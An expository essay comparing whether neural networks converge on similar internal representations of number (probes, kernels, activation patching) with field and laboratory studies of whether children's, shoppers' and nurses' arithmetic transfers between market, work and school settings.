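# Do concepts learned in different settings converge? Evidence from human arithmetic and neural networks

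## What convergence and transfer mean, and why number is the test case

Convergence means that separate learners end up with similar internal representations of the same things. Transfer means that a learner uses in a new setting what it learned in an old one. A setting is the circumstances in which a learner learns or uses something, such as a market stall, a written test or a kind of text. According to several hypotheses in machine learning, capable neural networks normally converge, while research on human arithmetic often finds that transfer fails. Both bear on practical questions about AI, such as whether values that developers train into a system in one setting hold in others, and whether what researchers find inside one model is also true of others.

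At a market in Kolkata, a customer asks a child for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15. The child works out 16 and 21 rupees in her head, asks for 37, and gives change from a 200-rupee note. For *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) sent undercover buyers to 201 such children. At least 95% got each transaction right by the second try, but only 32% of the same children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a written test.

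A researcher can compare two language models trained on different collections of text by feeding both the same list of animal words and mapping how each model arranges them. "Cat" will probably lie close to "dog" on both maps, with "jellyfish" farther away. Researchers have made such comparisons since the mid-2010s, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), they often find the maps similar, though far from identical.

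The children raise a question about transfer and the models raise one about convergence, and answering one question does not answer the other. Nearly all the market children succeed at the stall and most fail on paper. They have converged, at least in what they do, on setting-bound knowledge, which works where they learned it but fails elsewhere on problems of the same structure. Conversely, two learners could code numbers in very different ways and each apply their own way successfully in every setting.

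### What a network's representation is

A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers at each layer. Each number measures how active one artificial neuron is, and the whole list is the network's representation of the input at that layer. The list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron in the layer, so thousands of dimensions in current models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function f that assigns a vector f(x) to every input x.

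It makes no sense to compare these lists entry by entry, because the twelfth neuron in one network has no particular relation to the twelfth in another. The pattern of distances can still match. Suppose network A represents 7 as (1, 0) and 8 as (0.8, 0.6), while network B represents 7 as (0, 1) and 8 as (−0.6, 0.8). No entry agrees. But B's arrangement is A's turned through a quarter circle, and the inner product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add) is 0.8 in both networks. Huh and colleagues describe a network by the table of all such products,

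K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩,

which they call its kernel, and they measure convergence by how well two kernels match. The distances and directions among a learner's representations make up its geometry. In people, "representation" means the pattern of brain activity or the mental code that stands for something, and researchers see it far less directly.

### Reading a representation and changing it

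Two maps can have the same shape without containing the same information. To find out what information a network's representations contain, researchers usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads one property off them. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to read the last digit of a number. The probe learned from most of a language model's vectors for the numbers 0 to 999, each labelled with the correct digit, and was tested on the rest. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 85 for a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It did no better than chance for an LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory along the text, although both models had learned from the same text.

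A probe can score poorly on information that a network represents in a different form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The network represented stones by player rather than by colour, so probes for black versus white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" were right 99% of the time.

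High scores also mislead because a network may hold information that it never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that probes found information about how two noun phrases were related at nearly every location examined. But swapping the vectors at those locations between inputs changed the output as expected at only some of them.

Swaps of this kind are causal interventions: the researcher changes the network's internal activity and watches the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, explain two that build on probes. In amnesic probing the researcher trains a probe for a yes-or-no property, which yields a direction w in the network's space, and then subtracts from each representation h whatever lies along that direction:

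h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The inner product of h̃ and w is zero, so the probe can no longer detect the information. If the network now does its task much worse, it was relying on what the researcher removed. If its performance doesn't change, the test is inconclusive, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. The subtraction can also remove other information, in which case a drop in performance is weaker evidence that the network was using what the probe detected.

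Activation patching tests whether a network uses a part of its representation by replacing that part with the same part from another run. For example, suppose a probe reads whether the answer to a sum is even. The researcher runs the network on a sum with an even answer and saves the part of the representation that the probe reads, then runs it on a sum with an odd answer and overwrites the same part with the saved one. If the output shifts towards even numbers, the network uses that part. The researcher has to choose in advance which layer and word position to patch, and a wrong choice can hide a real effect.

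### Three levels at which learners can agree

Learners may have "the same" concept in three senses. They may share the geometry of their internal representations, the steps they follow from question to answer, or only the behaviour of giving the right answer when a situation calls for it. These senses also apply to a single learner who moves between settings. Barez and colleagues draw part of this distinction for networks. They call it weak universality when models arrive at the same algorithms, even with different internal codes, and strong universality when the codes themselves match.

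Geometric structure is also a matter of degree, as the last-digit experiment shows. In every trained model that Fu and colleagues examined, the number vectors contain a pattern that repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. At period 10, this pattern is stronger in the LSTM than in the transformer. But it guarantees only that the ten groups of numbers (those ending in 0, those ending in 1, and so on) do not all have the same average vector. If the members of each group scatter widely around their average, the groups overlap and no linear classifier can sort them, which is what happened in the LSTM. Fu and colleagues prove that no linear probe can beat chance without the repeating pattern, but that however strong the pattern is, the best linear probe may barely beat chance.

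The table sets a few cases side by side. The two pupils are an invented example.

| Case | Question | Geometry | Procedure | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market children in Delhi, at the stall and on a school test (Banerjee and colleagues) | Transfer | Not measured | Changes: 4% use pen and paper for goods they sell, 58% for sums without goods | Fails: at least 96% right at the stall, 15% on written division |
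| Transformer and LSTM with the same training text (Fu and colleagues) | Convergence | Partly agrees: same repeating pattern, last digit readable only in the transformer | Not compared | Not compared |
| Networks with weak but not strong universality (Barez and colleagues) | Convergence | Differs | Agrees | Can agree |
| Two pupils who answer 7 + 5, one by counting on from seven, one from memory | Convergence | Unknown | Differs | Agrees |

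Much of the disagreement about convergence comes from treating evidence at one level as if it settled questions at another. A high similarity score between two networks means that their internal representations have similar geometry. Researchers need other experiments to find out whether the networks calculate in the same way, or whether both would still answer correctly if a problem were reworded.

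### Three hypotheses of convergence

Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's cave, with images and text as shadows of a single world. They expect larger models and more varied tasks to drive the convergence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) separates a modest reading, on which models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data, from a strong one, on which they recover the structure of reality itself. Similarity scores could support the modest reading, but it is hard to see how they alone could establish the strong one.

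In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in image-recognition networks and proposed the universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A feature is a direction in a layer's activity that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve at a particular angle, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They had found a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several networks, but called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that two different features can be highly correlated, as a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would be.

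In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth claims that most physical systems have short summaries containing everything needed to predict them from a distance. In a box of bouncing balls, for example, chaos soon wipes out the details of each ball's position and speed, so predicting the box from a distance requires only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume. Under Wentworth's hypothesis, everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide variety of minds and machines will learn and use roughly the same ones. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives mathematical conditions that guarantee that two agents who make the same predictions can translate one's concepts into the other's.

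The three hypotheses make different claims, and one could be true while another is false. The Platonic hypothesis is about the geometry of whole representation spaces, and two networks could satisfy it while calculating differently. Universality is about the parts of networks, including the circuits that carry out calculations, so it also covers procedure. Wentworth's hypothesis is the broadest, because it is meant to include humans and covers using concepts as well as having them. Barez and colleagues judge that shared algorithms have better support than shared representations, for which the evidence is mostly similarity scores that recent studies found fragile. None of the three hypotheses is about transfer. A network could represent 7 exactly as every other network does and still fail to apply it to a problem in unfamiliar words.

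### Why number

Seven plus five is twelve whether one is counting rupees or centimetres, in Bengali or in English. Few other concepts have the same right answer everywhere. What counts as polite or fair varies from one community to the next, so two learners who disagree about it may each be right about their own surroundings, and their failure to converge would prove little.

Huh and colleagues concede that different senses may pick up different information, which may limit how far representations can converge. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour. This limit could not explain a failure to converge on number, because seven taps, seven onions and the word "seven" all carry the same number. Experimenters can also keep the structure of a sum fixed, change everything around it, and know the right answer.

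If any concept should converge, number should, so a clear failure here would be strong evidence against the idea that convergence is general. Success would be weaker evidence for it, because learners might agree about addition because addition is so uniform, and that gives no reason to expect them to agree about a concept like fairness.

Fu and colleagues found their repeating pattern in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no network involved. Networks may therefore represent numbers similarly partly because their training text comes from people who write in base ten and tend to mention the same numbers. This kind of convergence could occur even if the networks had not learned addition.

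Human arithmetic is made up of several abilities. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, a review of psychological research, lists counting, calculation, estimation, recall of facts, reasoning and word problems among its components, and reports that people can be strong in almost any one of them and weak in almost any other. A child who can total a bill but fails at long division may therefore lack a particular component while still having a sound concept of number.

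We can learn only a limited amount about language models from studying children. A child at a market stall learns arithmetic with onions and coins in her hands, and her mistakes cost her family money. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and even the small models in Fu and colleagues' experiments were trained on 10 billion tokens. The research methods differ too. A researcher can overwrite part of a network's activity in the middle of a sum, but with a child can usually only change the question and watch what she does. We can't predict how a model will do from children's failures to carry arithmetic from one setting to another, but those failures are a good reason to give a model the same calculation as a market bill and as a bare sum, and to check whether it uses the same internal directions for both.

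## Field studies of arithmetic at work and in school

### The same sum at a stall and on paper

The best-known comparison of market calculations with sums given without context involved only five children. In *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985) tested four boys and a girl who worked as street vendors in Recife, Brazil. The children were aged 9 to 15 and had one to eight years of schooling. Researchers posed as customers, asked for prices and change, and had the children explain their answers. Within a week, they returned with pencil, paper and a formal test.

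For this test, the researchers reused calculations each child had already done correctly at the stall. They set some as bare sums, such as 105 + 105, and others as short word problems, such as working out what Mary pays for some bananas. The children answered 98.2% of the 63 stall questions correctly, 73.7% of the 61 word problems and 36.8% of the 38 bare sums.

One of the vendors, a twelve-year-old whom the paper calls M, was selling coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each when a customer asked for ten. Brazilian third-graders like M learn to multiply by ten by writing a zero after the number. M instead started from the price of three coconuts and gave running totals of 105, 210, 315 and 350:

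35 × 10 = (3 × 35) + (3 × 35) + (3 × 35) + 35 = 350

This takes more steps than writing a zero, and M had to remember both the total so far and how many coconuts were left to add. For four coconuts, M added 30 and then 5 to 105, and got 140. On the formal test, M wrote 200 as the answer to 35 × 4. M correctly multiplied 5 by 4 to get 20, and carried the 2. M should then have multiplied the 3 by 4 and added the 2, but instead added the 2 to the 3, multiplied the resulting 5 by 4, and wrote 20 in front of the zero.

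A nine-year-old made a similar mistake with 40 × 3 on paper, putting down the zero and adding 4 and 3 to get 70. At the stall, the same child counted "40, 80, 120".

With only five children, the statistical tests are weak evidence. Scores at the stall differed significantly from scores on the bare sums but not from scores on the word problems, so it is unclear whether the children found the word problems any harder than those at the stall. The researchers also changed some calculations for the formal test, for example by turning 500 − 385 into 385 + 115. These changes don't explain the low scores, because the children did slightly better on the changed questions than on the unchanged ones.

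Carraher and colleagues think the children used a different method in each place. At the stall they combined quantities in their heads, and on paper they moved digits around according to rules they had only half learned. The researchers reject the idea that the children could only think about concrete things, since having coconuts in view doesn't make 3 × 35 any easier. But they don't recommend leaving children to their own methods, because repeated addition becomes unworkable with large numbers.

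### Adults at work

Adults who have finished school show a similar gap. In the early 1980s the anthropologist Jean Lave directed the Adult Math Project, which compared Californian shoppers' arithmetic in the supermarket with their arithmetic on paper. You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Adult Math Project*, a secondary account, reports that 35 shoppers scored 98% in the supermarket and 59% on paper.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because shoppers choose which prices to compare and can give up on an awkward comparison, whereas people taking a test have to attempt every question. The Recife study is stronger in this respect because the customer chose the questions and the test reused the numbers. Lave's *Introduction* to a published symposium on everyday problem-solving uses the heading "Situationally Specific Practice", which sums up the view that arithmetic is part of the activity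 it serves and that people do not simply carry it from place to place.

Sylvia Scribner's studies of an American dairy, published in 1984, concern efficiency more than accuracy. To fill an order for ten cartons of milk when a full case holds sixteen, a loader can take six cartons out of a full case or add two to a case that already holds eight. Adding two requires less lifting. Scribner found that dairy workers used more economical strategies than students did. This is good evidence that experience at work changes people's procedures, but it is little evidence about transfer, since the students could also fill the order.

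Nurses have formal training in the calculations they do at work. Hoyles, Noss and Pozzi (2001), in *Proportional Reasoning in Nursing Practice*, studied how experienced nurses work out drug doses on the ward. Away from the ward, the nurses described the single method they had learned in training. On the ward, they used a range of correct methods that relied on a drug's concentration staying the same however much of it they drew up.

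Suppose an ampoule contains 100 milligrams of a drug in 2 millilitres, and the patient needs 75 milligrams. A standard formula divides the dose needed by the dose in the ampoule and multiplies by the volume:

(75 / 100) × 2 = 1.5 ml

A nurse who uses the drug every day might reason instead that 50 milligrams is one millilitre and 25 is half a millilitre, so 75 is one and a half. Both methods depend on proportion, but according to Hoyles and colleagues, nurses' methods varied with the drug, its packaging, the quantities and how the ward organised its work.

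In a second study, *Abstraction in Expertise*, Noss, Hoyles and Pozzi (2002) interviewed nurses about simulated versions of tasks that had caused problems on the ward. They describe the nurses' understanding of concentration as a "situated abstraction" because the nurses could combine their mathematics with their professional knowledge, but had difficulty doing so in tasks too distant from their work. On this account, knowledge can be more or less tied to its setting, and how well people can apply it to a new problem depends on how much that problem differs from familiar ones.

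### How far market arithmetic stretches

The Indian studies are much larger than the older ones and show that distance more clearly. Between 2015 and 2024, Banerjee and colleagues tested 1,436 children who worked in the markets of Kolkata and Delhi. To sell potatoes and onions to an undercover buyer, a child had to do four operations: two multiplications (0.8 × 20 and 1.4 × 15), an addition for the total (16 + 21 = 37), and a subtraction for the change (200 − 37 = 163 rupees).

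The buyers avoided common quantities, such as 500 grams or a kilogram, whose prices a child might know by heart. If a child got the total wrong, the buyer gave them a second try by asking whether they were sure. In the Delhi studies, the researchers also accepted the rounding customary in Indian markets. For an exact price of 35.5 rupees, they would count 30, 35, 36 or 40 as correct. A near-perfect market score therefore means that the child charged an acceptable price, though not always the exact one.

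In Delhi, the researchers then described five imaginary sales to 400 working children and let them use pen and paper. The sales started with the child's own goods and became steadily less familiar. The researchers gave the same problems to 200 children from nearby schools. The table shows how many children in each group answered correctly after one chance to correct a mistake.

| Imaginary sale | Working children | Schoolchildren |
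|---|---|---|
| The child's usual good at its usual price | 96% | 96% |
| The same good at a new price | 88% | 98% |
| The same good plus an unfamiliar one, both by the kilogram | 69% | 96% |
| One unfamiliar good, in an unfamiliar unit (such as bananas by the piece) | 63% | 95% |
| Two unfamiliar goods, in an unfamiliar unit | 61% | 94% |

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the working children's decline to the increasing amount of new information and number of operations. The fourth sale doesn't fit this explanation very well, because it involves one good at a new price, like the second sale, but the score is 25 points lower. Scores on all three sales with an unfamiliar good are in the sixties, whether the child had to price one good or two. Unfamiliarity may therefore matter more than the number of steps, although the numbers also differed between sales.

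The children's methods changed as well. Only 4% used pen and paper for a good they sold themselves. The share rose to 29% for two goods in familiar units, 41% for two goods in unfamiliar units, and 58% on the written school test. As the problems became less like their work at the stall, more children used school methods, which they had not mastered.

In a later Delhi study, 44% of children described rounding or splitting up a number when asked how they had priced goods from their own stalls, and 36% did so when the prices were new. To multiply 11 by 43, for example, a child can take ten 43s and add one more. These methods depend on the base-ten structure of numbers, as the written procedures taught in school do. But the children made little use of rounding or splitting on school-like problems. They got 67% of problems right when a number ended in 1 or 9, which makes rounding easy, and 64%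 when it didn't.

### Schoolchildren in a market

The schoolchildren were about the same age as the market children and on average a full grade ahead. On the written test, 56% of the schoolchildren could divide, compared with 15% of the market children. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether the schoolchildren could use this arithmetic in a market by setting up a pretend one in the classroom, with plastic goods and plastic money. Each child played the seller and an interviewer played the customer. The children could use pen and paper and take as long as they liked, but only 63%, 51% and 69% calculated the correct amount due in the three purchases.

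Their written work was laborious. Over all the exercises, pupils wrote down an average of 102 numbers and 22 operations. Nearly half repeated an operation, and 17% made heavy use of tally marks or counted in ones, twos or fours. Some worked out 24 × 8 by writing 24 eight times and adding. This resembles M's method with the coconuts, except that M went up in threes and didn't need paper.

In late 2022 the researchers repeated the pretend market with 271 other pupils under conditions closer to those of a real market. They took away pen and paper and set a four-minute limit. Only 10% gave the right change.

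They also gave both groups a word problem, reasoning that pupils would know this kind of exercise and working children would know the task it described. A boy, Vishal, takes 200 rupees to a market where peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes cost 90. He buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes, and the child has to work out how much money he has left. The peas cost 45 rupees. The tomatoes would cost 20 rupees at 100 rupees a kilogram, so at 90 they cost 18. Vishal has spent 63 rupees and has 137 left.

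On the first attempt, 36% of the working children and 1% of the pupils solved this problem. With a second attempt and a hint to break the problem into parts and round the numbers, the figures rose to 50% and 5%. The hint itself does not seem to have helped the pupils, because those who tried again without it did as well as those who received it.

It is easy to read too much into the 1%, the most striking number in the study, because nobody could use pen and paper for Vishal's shopping. When pupils in the 2017 study could write, they got 94% to 98% of the imaginary sales right, beating the market children on every sale except the first, where the two groups tied. Those pupils could clearly apply school arithmetic to buying and selling. The pupils given Vishal's problem were also about a grade lower, in grades 7 and 8 rather than 8 and 9.

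So the 1% reflects weak mental arithmetic as well as any failure of transfer. To separate the two, a researcher could give pupils the same four operations as bare numbers, again without paper. If nearly everyone failed, the market setting would explain little of the result.

The lack of paper can't be the whole explanation, however, because the pupils had paper in the first pretend market and still did far worse than on imaginary sales of two goods. Banerjee and colleagues concede that the unfamiliar game may have distracted the pupils, for example by exciting them.

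### Other explanations for the gap

Esther Duflo, one of the economists who ran the Indian studies, told The Hechinger Report that the market children are "really not able to go from street math to formal math". Accepting this requires ruling out more mundane reasons why a child might do well at a stall and badly on a test, and Banerjee and colleagues checked several.

Memory explains some of the children's success but not most of it. The purchases involved unusual quantities, and 88% of the Delhi children could handle a new price. Still, knowing their own prices evidently helped the children. When 117 of the Kolkata children heard about imaginary sales with other goods and prices, only 52% on average got them right, compared with at least 95% for real purchases.

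Almost all the children also did the calculations themselves. In Delhi, only one child used a calculator, and 2% had help from someone else at the stall. A lack of reward doesn't explain why they failed the school test either. The researchers offered randomly chosen children 10 rupees for every correct answer, and these children did no better than the rest.

The written format doesn't seem to explain the children's difficulty with the sums, since hearing similar problems didn't help. On the written test, 32% of the children passed at division and 54% at subtraction. When interviewers in Kolkata read the problems aloud, 3% solved the division and 43% the subtraction.

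The evidence on stress is weaker. For 372 working children in Delhi, the researchers randomly varied whether the market problems came before the bare subtractions and whether the interviewer opened with encouraging words. Making either change, or both, did not improve the children's subtraction. But only one of these three treatments produced a statistically significant reduction in reported stress, of about a third of a standard deviation. If being taken aside for a school test greatly upsets a child, so small a reduction might not be enough to improve the child's subtraction.

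A more serious problem is that the market stall and the school test require different operations. The test ends with long division, and Carraher and colleagues observed that street vendors in Recife divide much less often than they add, subtract or multiply. A market child who fails at division may have had no division skill to transfer. The test is also cumulative, so a child who makes a mistake in subtraction gets no credit for division.

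Subtraction is a fairer comparison because sellers subtract whenever they give change. Only about half of the children in each city passed the written subtraction, though nearly all gave correct change. But the two tasks may involve different procedures. One Recife vendor sold two coconuts for 80 cruzeiros, took a 500-cruzeiro note and said "80, 90, 100, 420". The child counted up from the price to a round hundred, which avoids the borrowing that makes written subtraction difficult.

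In the last Delhi study, Banerjee and colleagues properly matched problems about goods with problems that used only numbers. They read out additions and multiplications of both kinds, and balanced the two sets so that the same numbers appeared in each. Working children did better on the problems about goods (72% correct versus 64%), while pupils did better on those with only numbers (78% versus 73%).

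This result supports the claim that each group does better with the kind of problem it practises. It also shows that the goods alone have a modest effect. Removing them lowered the working children's scores by 8 percentage points, while the gap between the stall and written division was about 80. Most of that larger gap probably comes from the choice of operation and the written procedures, and only a little from abstraction itself.

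Selection might explain some of the difference between market children and pupils, but not why the same child does well at the stall and badly on the test. Child labour is illegal in India, so there is no list of working children from which to draw a representative sample. The researchers approached the children they could find, and in Kolkata 84 of 285 refused to take part. Parents may also be more likely to let a child handle money if the child is quick with numbers. The working children did about as well on the school test as other children in their regions, but they may have been good at mental arithmetic before they started selling.

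The effects of schooling are also hard to isolate. Working children who were still at school did almost twice as well on bare subtractions as those who had left, but no better on Vishal's shopping. This suggests that lessons improved only the arithmetic that schools test. But children who stay at school probably differ from those who leave in other ways, and the researchers could not assign children to either group.

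Working-memory load (how much a person has to keep in mind at once) could also explain the difference in scores. Vishal's problem requires a child to remember one price while working out the next, which market children practise every day and pupils who write everything down hardly practise at all. If the pupils are worse at this, they would score lower on any long mental sum, whether or not it was about vegetables.

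### Two concepts of number, or one concept with two procedures?

M gets 140 for four coconuts but 200 for 35 × 4. M may have two concepts of number, one for coconuts and money and another for written figures. Or M may have one concept and two procedures, with the setting determining which procedure M uses. If so, M understands 35 and 4 equally well in both settings, but goes wrong when pencil and paper prompt a carrying routine that M hasn't mastered. Banerjee and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind, in which working children do badly on school problems because they fall back on school procedures they know poorly.

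An incident from the Recife test supports this. A child added 420 and 80 on paper and got 130, apparently by adding the 8 twice, as one would use a digit twice in multiplication. The researcher then asked the child to do the same sum aloud. The child began "100, 200", stopped, said that this was wrong, and answered 500. The child was still taking a test, with no coconuts or customer, and got the right answer by changing the procedure.

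Geoffrey Saxe's *Candy Selling and Math Learning* found that Brazilian children who sold sweets and attended school used their street methods on school problems, and also used some limited parts of school mathematics in their selling. It is hard to see how they could do this without recognising the numbers in both places as the same.

Telling children to think of a bare sum as a sale did not detectably improve their scores, which is evidence against the idea that they only need the right cue. Banerjee and colleagues gave a hint of this kind to some working children in Delhi and a hint to round to others. The first changed scores by −2 percentage points and the second by +1, and neither result was distinguishable from zero. The sale hint could be expected to add only a little, because putting goods into a problem raises scores by only about 8 points. But the confidence interval rules out a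 gain of more than 5 points, so the hint's effect was smaller than that of the goods themselves.

If a cue prompts children to use the school procedure, it is more likely to be a written problem than the lack of any mention of goods. In the 2017 Delhi study, 85 working children heard sums with numbers that were easy to round. Pen and paper were available, and 18% used them when the sum mentioned goods, compared with 21% when it didn't. On the written test, more than half the children used paper.

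The evidence from nurses suggests a possibility between the two descriptions. The nurses had a single concept of concentration that covered many drugs and doses, but they couldn't use it equally well everywhere. A child who sells at a market may likewise have a single concept of number and still be unable to apply it to a problem too unlike selling, even with a hint.

Another observation from Recife fits poorly with the one-concept view. An eleven-year-old was given a word problem in which one fisherman catches 50 fish and a luckier one catches five times as many. The child wrote 360 and answered that the lucky fisherman had caught 36. This child could price six kilograms of watermelon at 50 cruzeiros without pausing, and surely knew that 36 is less than 50. In such cases, Carraher and colleagues saw no sign that the children checked their written results against the problem. Having one concept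 of number is evidently not enough to make a child compare the results of two procedures.

On balance the evidence favours one concept with two procedures, but it consists of children's answers, scrap paper and accounts of their methods, and we cannot tell from these how a child's brain codes the numbers. A simpler test would be to show M both answers, 140 and 200, and ask whether four coconuts can cost both. If M saw at once that one of them had to be wrong, it would be hard to argue that they came from separate concepts of number.

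## Laboratory experiments on transfer

Market children and pupils differ in much more than where they learned arithmetic, and researchers cannot randomly assign children to grow up working in markets. Laboratory experiments can reduce this problem by randomly assigning what each participant learns. With enough people, the groups will be about equally able, motivated and schooled, so a later difference between them probably comes from the teaching. However, participants may spend only an hour on a new method, whereas market children practise theirs for years. Some of the best-known experiments also involve only one or two dozen students.

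### Identical elements

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth challenged the belief that difficult school subjects such as Latin train the mind in general. They had a few people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on larger rectangles and on other shapes. The practice helped much less with the new figures than with the familiar ones. According to Thorndike's theory of identical elements, practice at one task improves another only as far as the two share elements, such as facts or steps.

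This would explain why selling vegetables doesn't teach long division, since sellers rarely divide. But the theory is vague about what an element is. M used the same numbers but different steps when pricing four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each and when later working out 35 × 4 on paper. The theory predicts that M would succeed on paper if the elements are numbers, but fail if they are steps. It therefore fits either result unless researchers list the elements before the test.

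### Knowing a method and thinking of it

A doctor cannot operate on a patient's stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students this problem after a story with the same solution. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined, and the mines explode under a large force. He splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they arrive together. When the researchers said that the story might help, 76% of students found at least part of the converging solution, compared with 8% of students who read no story. In another version, the general splits his army in the same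 way, but to put on a parade that people can see all over the country. After reading this version, 49% of students found the solution, so the story helped more when its problem matched as well as its solution.

In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones, supposedly to test their recall. They then tried the tumour problem. The researchers randomly chose 12 of them to read an extra sentence saying that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of those 12 solved the problem. Of the 15 who didn't read the hint, only 3 solved the problem, and 2 of those 3 gave an incomplete solution and said they hadn't thought of using the stories.

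The two groups had remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. According to the retrieval account of failed transfer, the students without the hint had the knowledge they needed but didn't think to use it. The difference between the groups is hard to explain by identical elements, because the story and the problem shared the same elements for both groups.

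Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Pedone et al. (2001) give typical figures for these experiments. About 10% of people find the solution without a story. Among people who read one, about 30% find it unaided and roughly another 50% find it after a hint. The remaining fifth or so fail even with the hint, so retrieval is not the only obstacle.

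The evidence is mixed on whether people notice a useful story more readily if they are already stuck on the problem. In Gick and Holyoak's last experiment, 35% of students who read the story during a break from the tumour problem solved it before any hint, no more than among those who read the story first. However, Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people used clues without prompting when they came across them after leaving a problem unsolved.

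A change of setting makes retrieval harder. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) had students read two stories with the converging solution and write down how the stories were alike. When tested immediately, 47% solved the tumour problem without a hint. In a second experiment, students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the problem, and 11% solved it without a hint, about what one would expect with no story. After a week, 7% did. A hint raised the solution rate to 71% after the questionnaire and 47% after a week.

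Transfer was little worse after a week than after half an hour, so Catrambone and Holyoak attribute its decline more to the change of setting than to the passage of time. They concede that the two effects are hard to separate.

Banerjee and colleagues gave market children a hint to think of a bare sum as a sale, but it made no detectable difference. A failure of retrieval is therefore a less likely explanation for the children's difficulty.

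### From algebra to physics and back

Some knowledge transfers without a hint. For *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, Bassok and Holyoak (1989) chose two school topics with the same mathematical structure. An arithmetic progression is a series of numbers that grows by a constant amount d, so that its nth term is

aₙ = a₁ + (n − 1)d

If a child's weekly allowance starts at 50 cents on her sixth birthday and rises by 25 cents every birthday, it reaches 50 + 9 × 25 = 275 cents on her fifteenth. In physics, a body that starts at speed v₀ and accelerates at a constant rate a for t seconds reaches the speed

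v₁ = v₀ + at

A racing car that accelerates steadily from 44 to 55 metres per second in 11 seconds gains one metre per second every second. The starting speed corresponds to the first term, the acceleration to the constant amount d, and the seconds to the steps between terms.

Twelve able ninth-graders who knew neither the algebra topic nor the physics topic were randomly split into two groups of six. One group studied the algebra chapter and the other the physics chapter, until each student could solve every problem on a test. The next day they tried problems from the topic they hadn't studied. The algebra students used their new formulas on 13 of 18 physics problems, while the physics students used theirs on only 2 of 18 algebra problems, both by the same student.

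That student's remarks show how much effort it took her. In a problem about a tree whose diameter grew by the same amount each month, she said the growth was "something like acceleration" and called the first diameter "the beginning speed". On the next problem, about metal rods, she spoke of "the first amount", as if she had begun to form the general idea that the algebra students had learned directly. The algebra students showed no sign of finding the physics problems unfamiliar.

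Both groups got 94% of the new problems right. But the physics students used methods they already knew, such as adding the amounts one by one, and took almost twice as long on the problem that required a sum.

In a second experiment, 22 college students studied the algebra chapter, each with worked examples about only one theme. Those whose examples were all about motion later used the formulas for 85% of problems about money or people. This is evidence against the explanation that motion problems are simply poor examples to learn from, since the same kind of problem produced transfer when it illustrated algebra and almost none when it was taught as physics.

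In the third experiment, 32 students learned the algebra and then tried the physics problems. Before the problems, each student read one of three texts. Those who read five pages explaining speed and acceleration, without formulas, used the algebra on 35% of the problems. Those who read a general introduction to physics of the same length used it on 59%, as did those who read only a short paragraph. Learning what acceleration means made students less likely to see that they could treat it like any other steadily growing quantity.

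Market arithmetic may be tied to its content in the same way, since it always involves rupees and kilograms, just as physics formulas involve metres and seconds. But the physics students still got the answers, while many of the market children didn't.

### Abstract and concrete examples

In 2008 Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler argued that concrete examples hinder transfer. They taught college students a kind of addition with only three elements, in which totals wrap around as hours do on a clock. Some students learned it with arbitrary symbols, others with concrete examples such as measuring cups. All then had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game with the same structure.

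*Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (Ohio State University, 2008) reports that students who learned a concept from concrete examples couldn't apply it to a new situation, while students who learned it from symbols were much more likely to do so. *The Psychologist* reports that purely abstract teaching also worked better than a mixture of abstract and concrete teaching.

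However, the game had arbitrary rules and objects with no relevant meaning, so it resembled the symbols more than the cups. In *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics* (2011), De Bock, Deprez and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and added a concrete final task. Students taught abstractly again did better on the abstract task, but those taught concretely did better on the concrete one. *The Disappearing "Advantage of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"* (2020) reports that minor changes to the lessons cast doubt on the original claim.

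In De Bock and colleagues' study, students did best when the test resembled the lesson, as Thorndike would have expected. Bassok and Holyoak's experiments are better evidence for abstract teaching, because their algebra students solved problems with unfamiliar content even when all their examples had shared a single theme.

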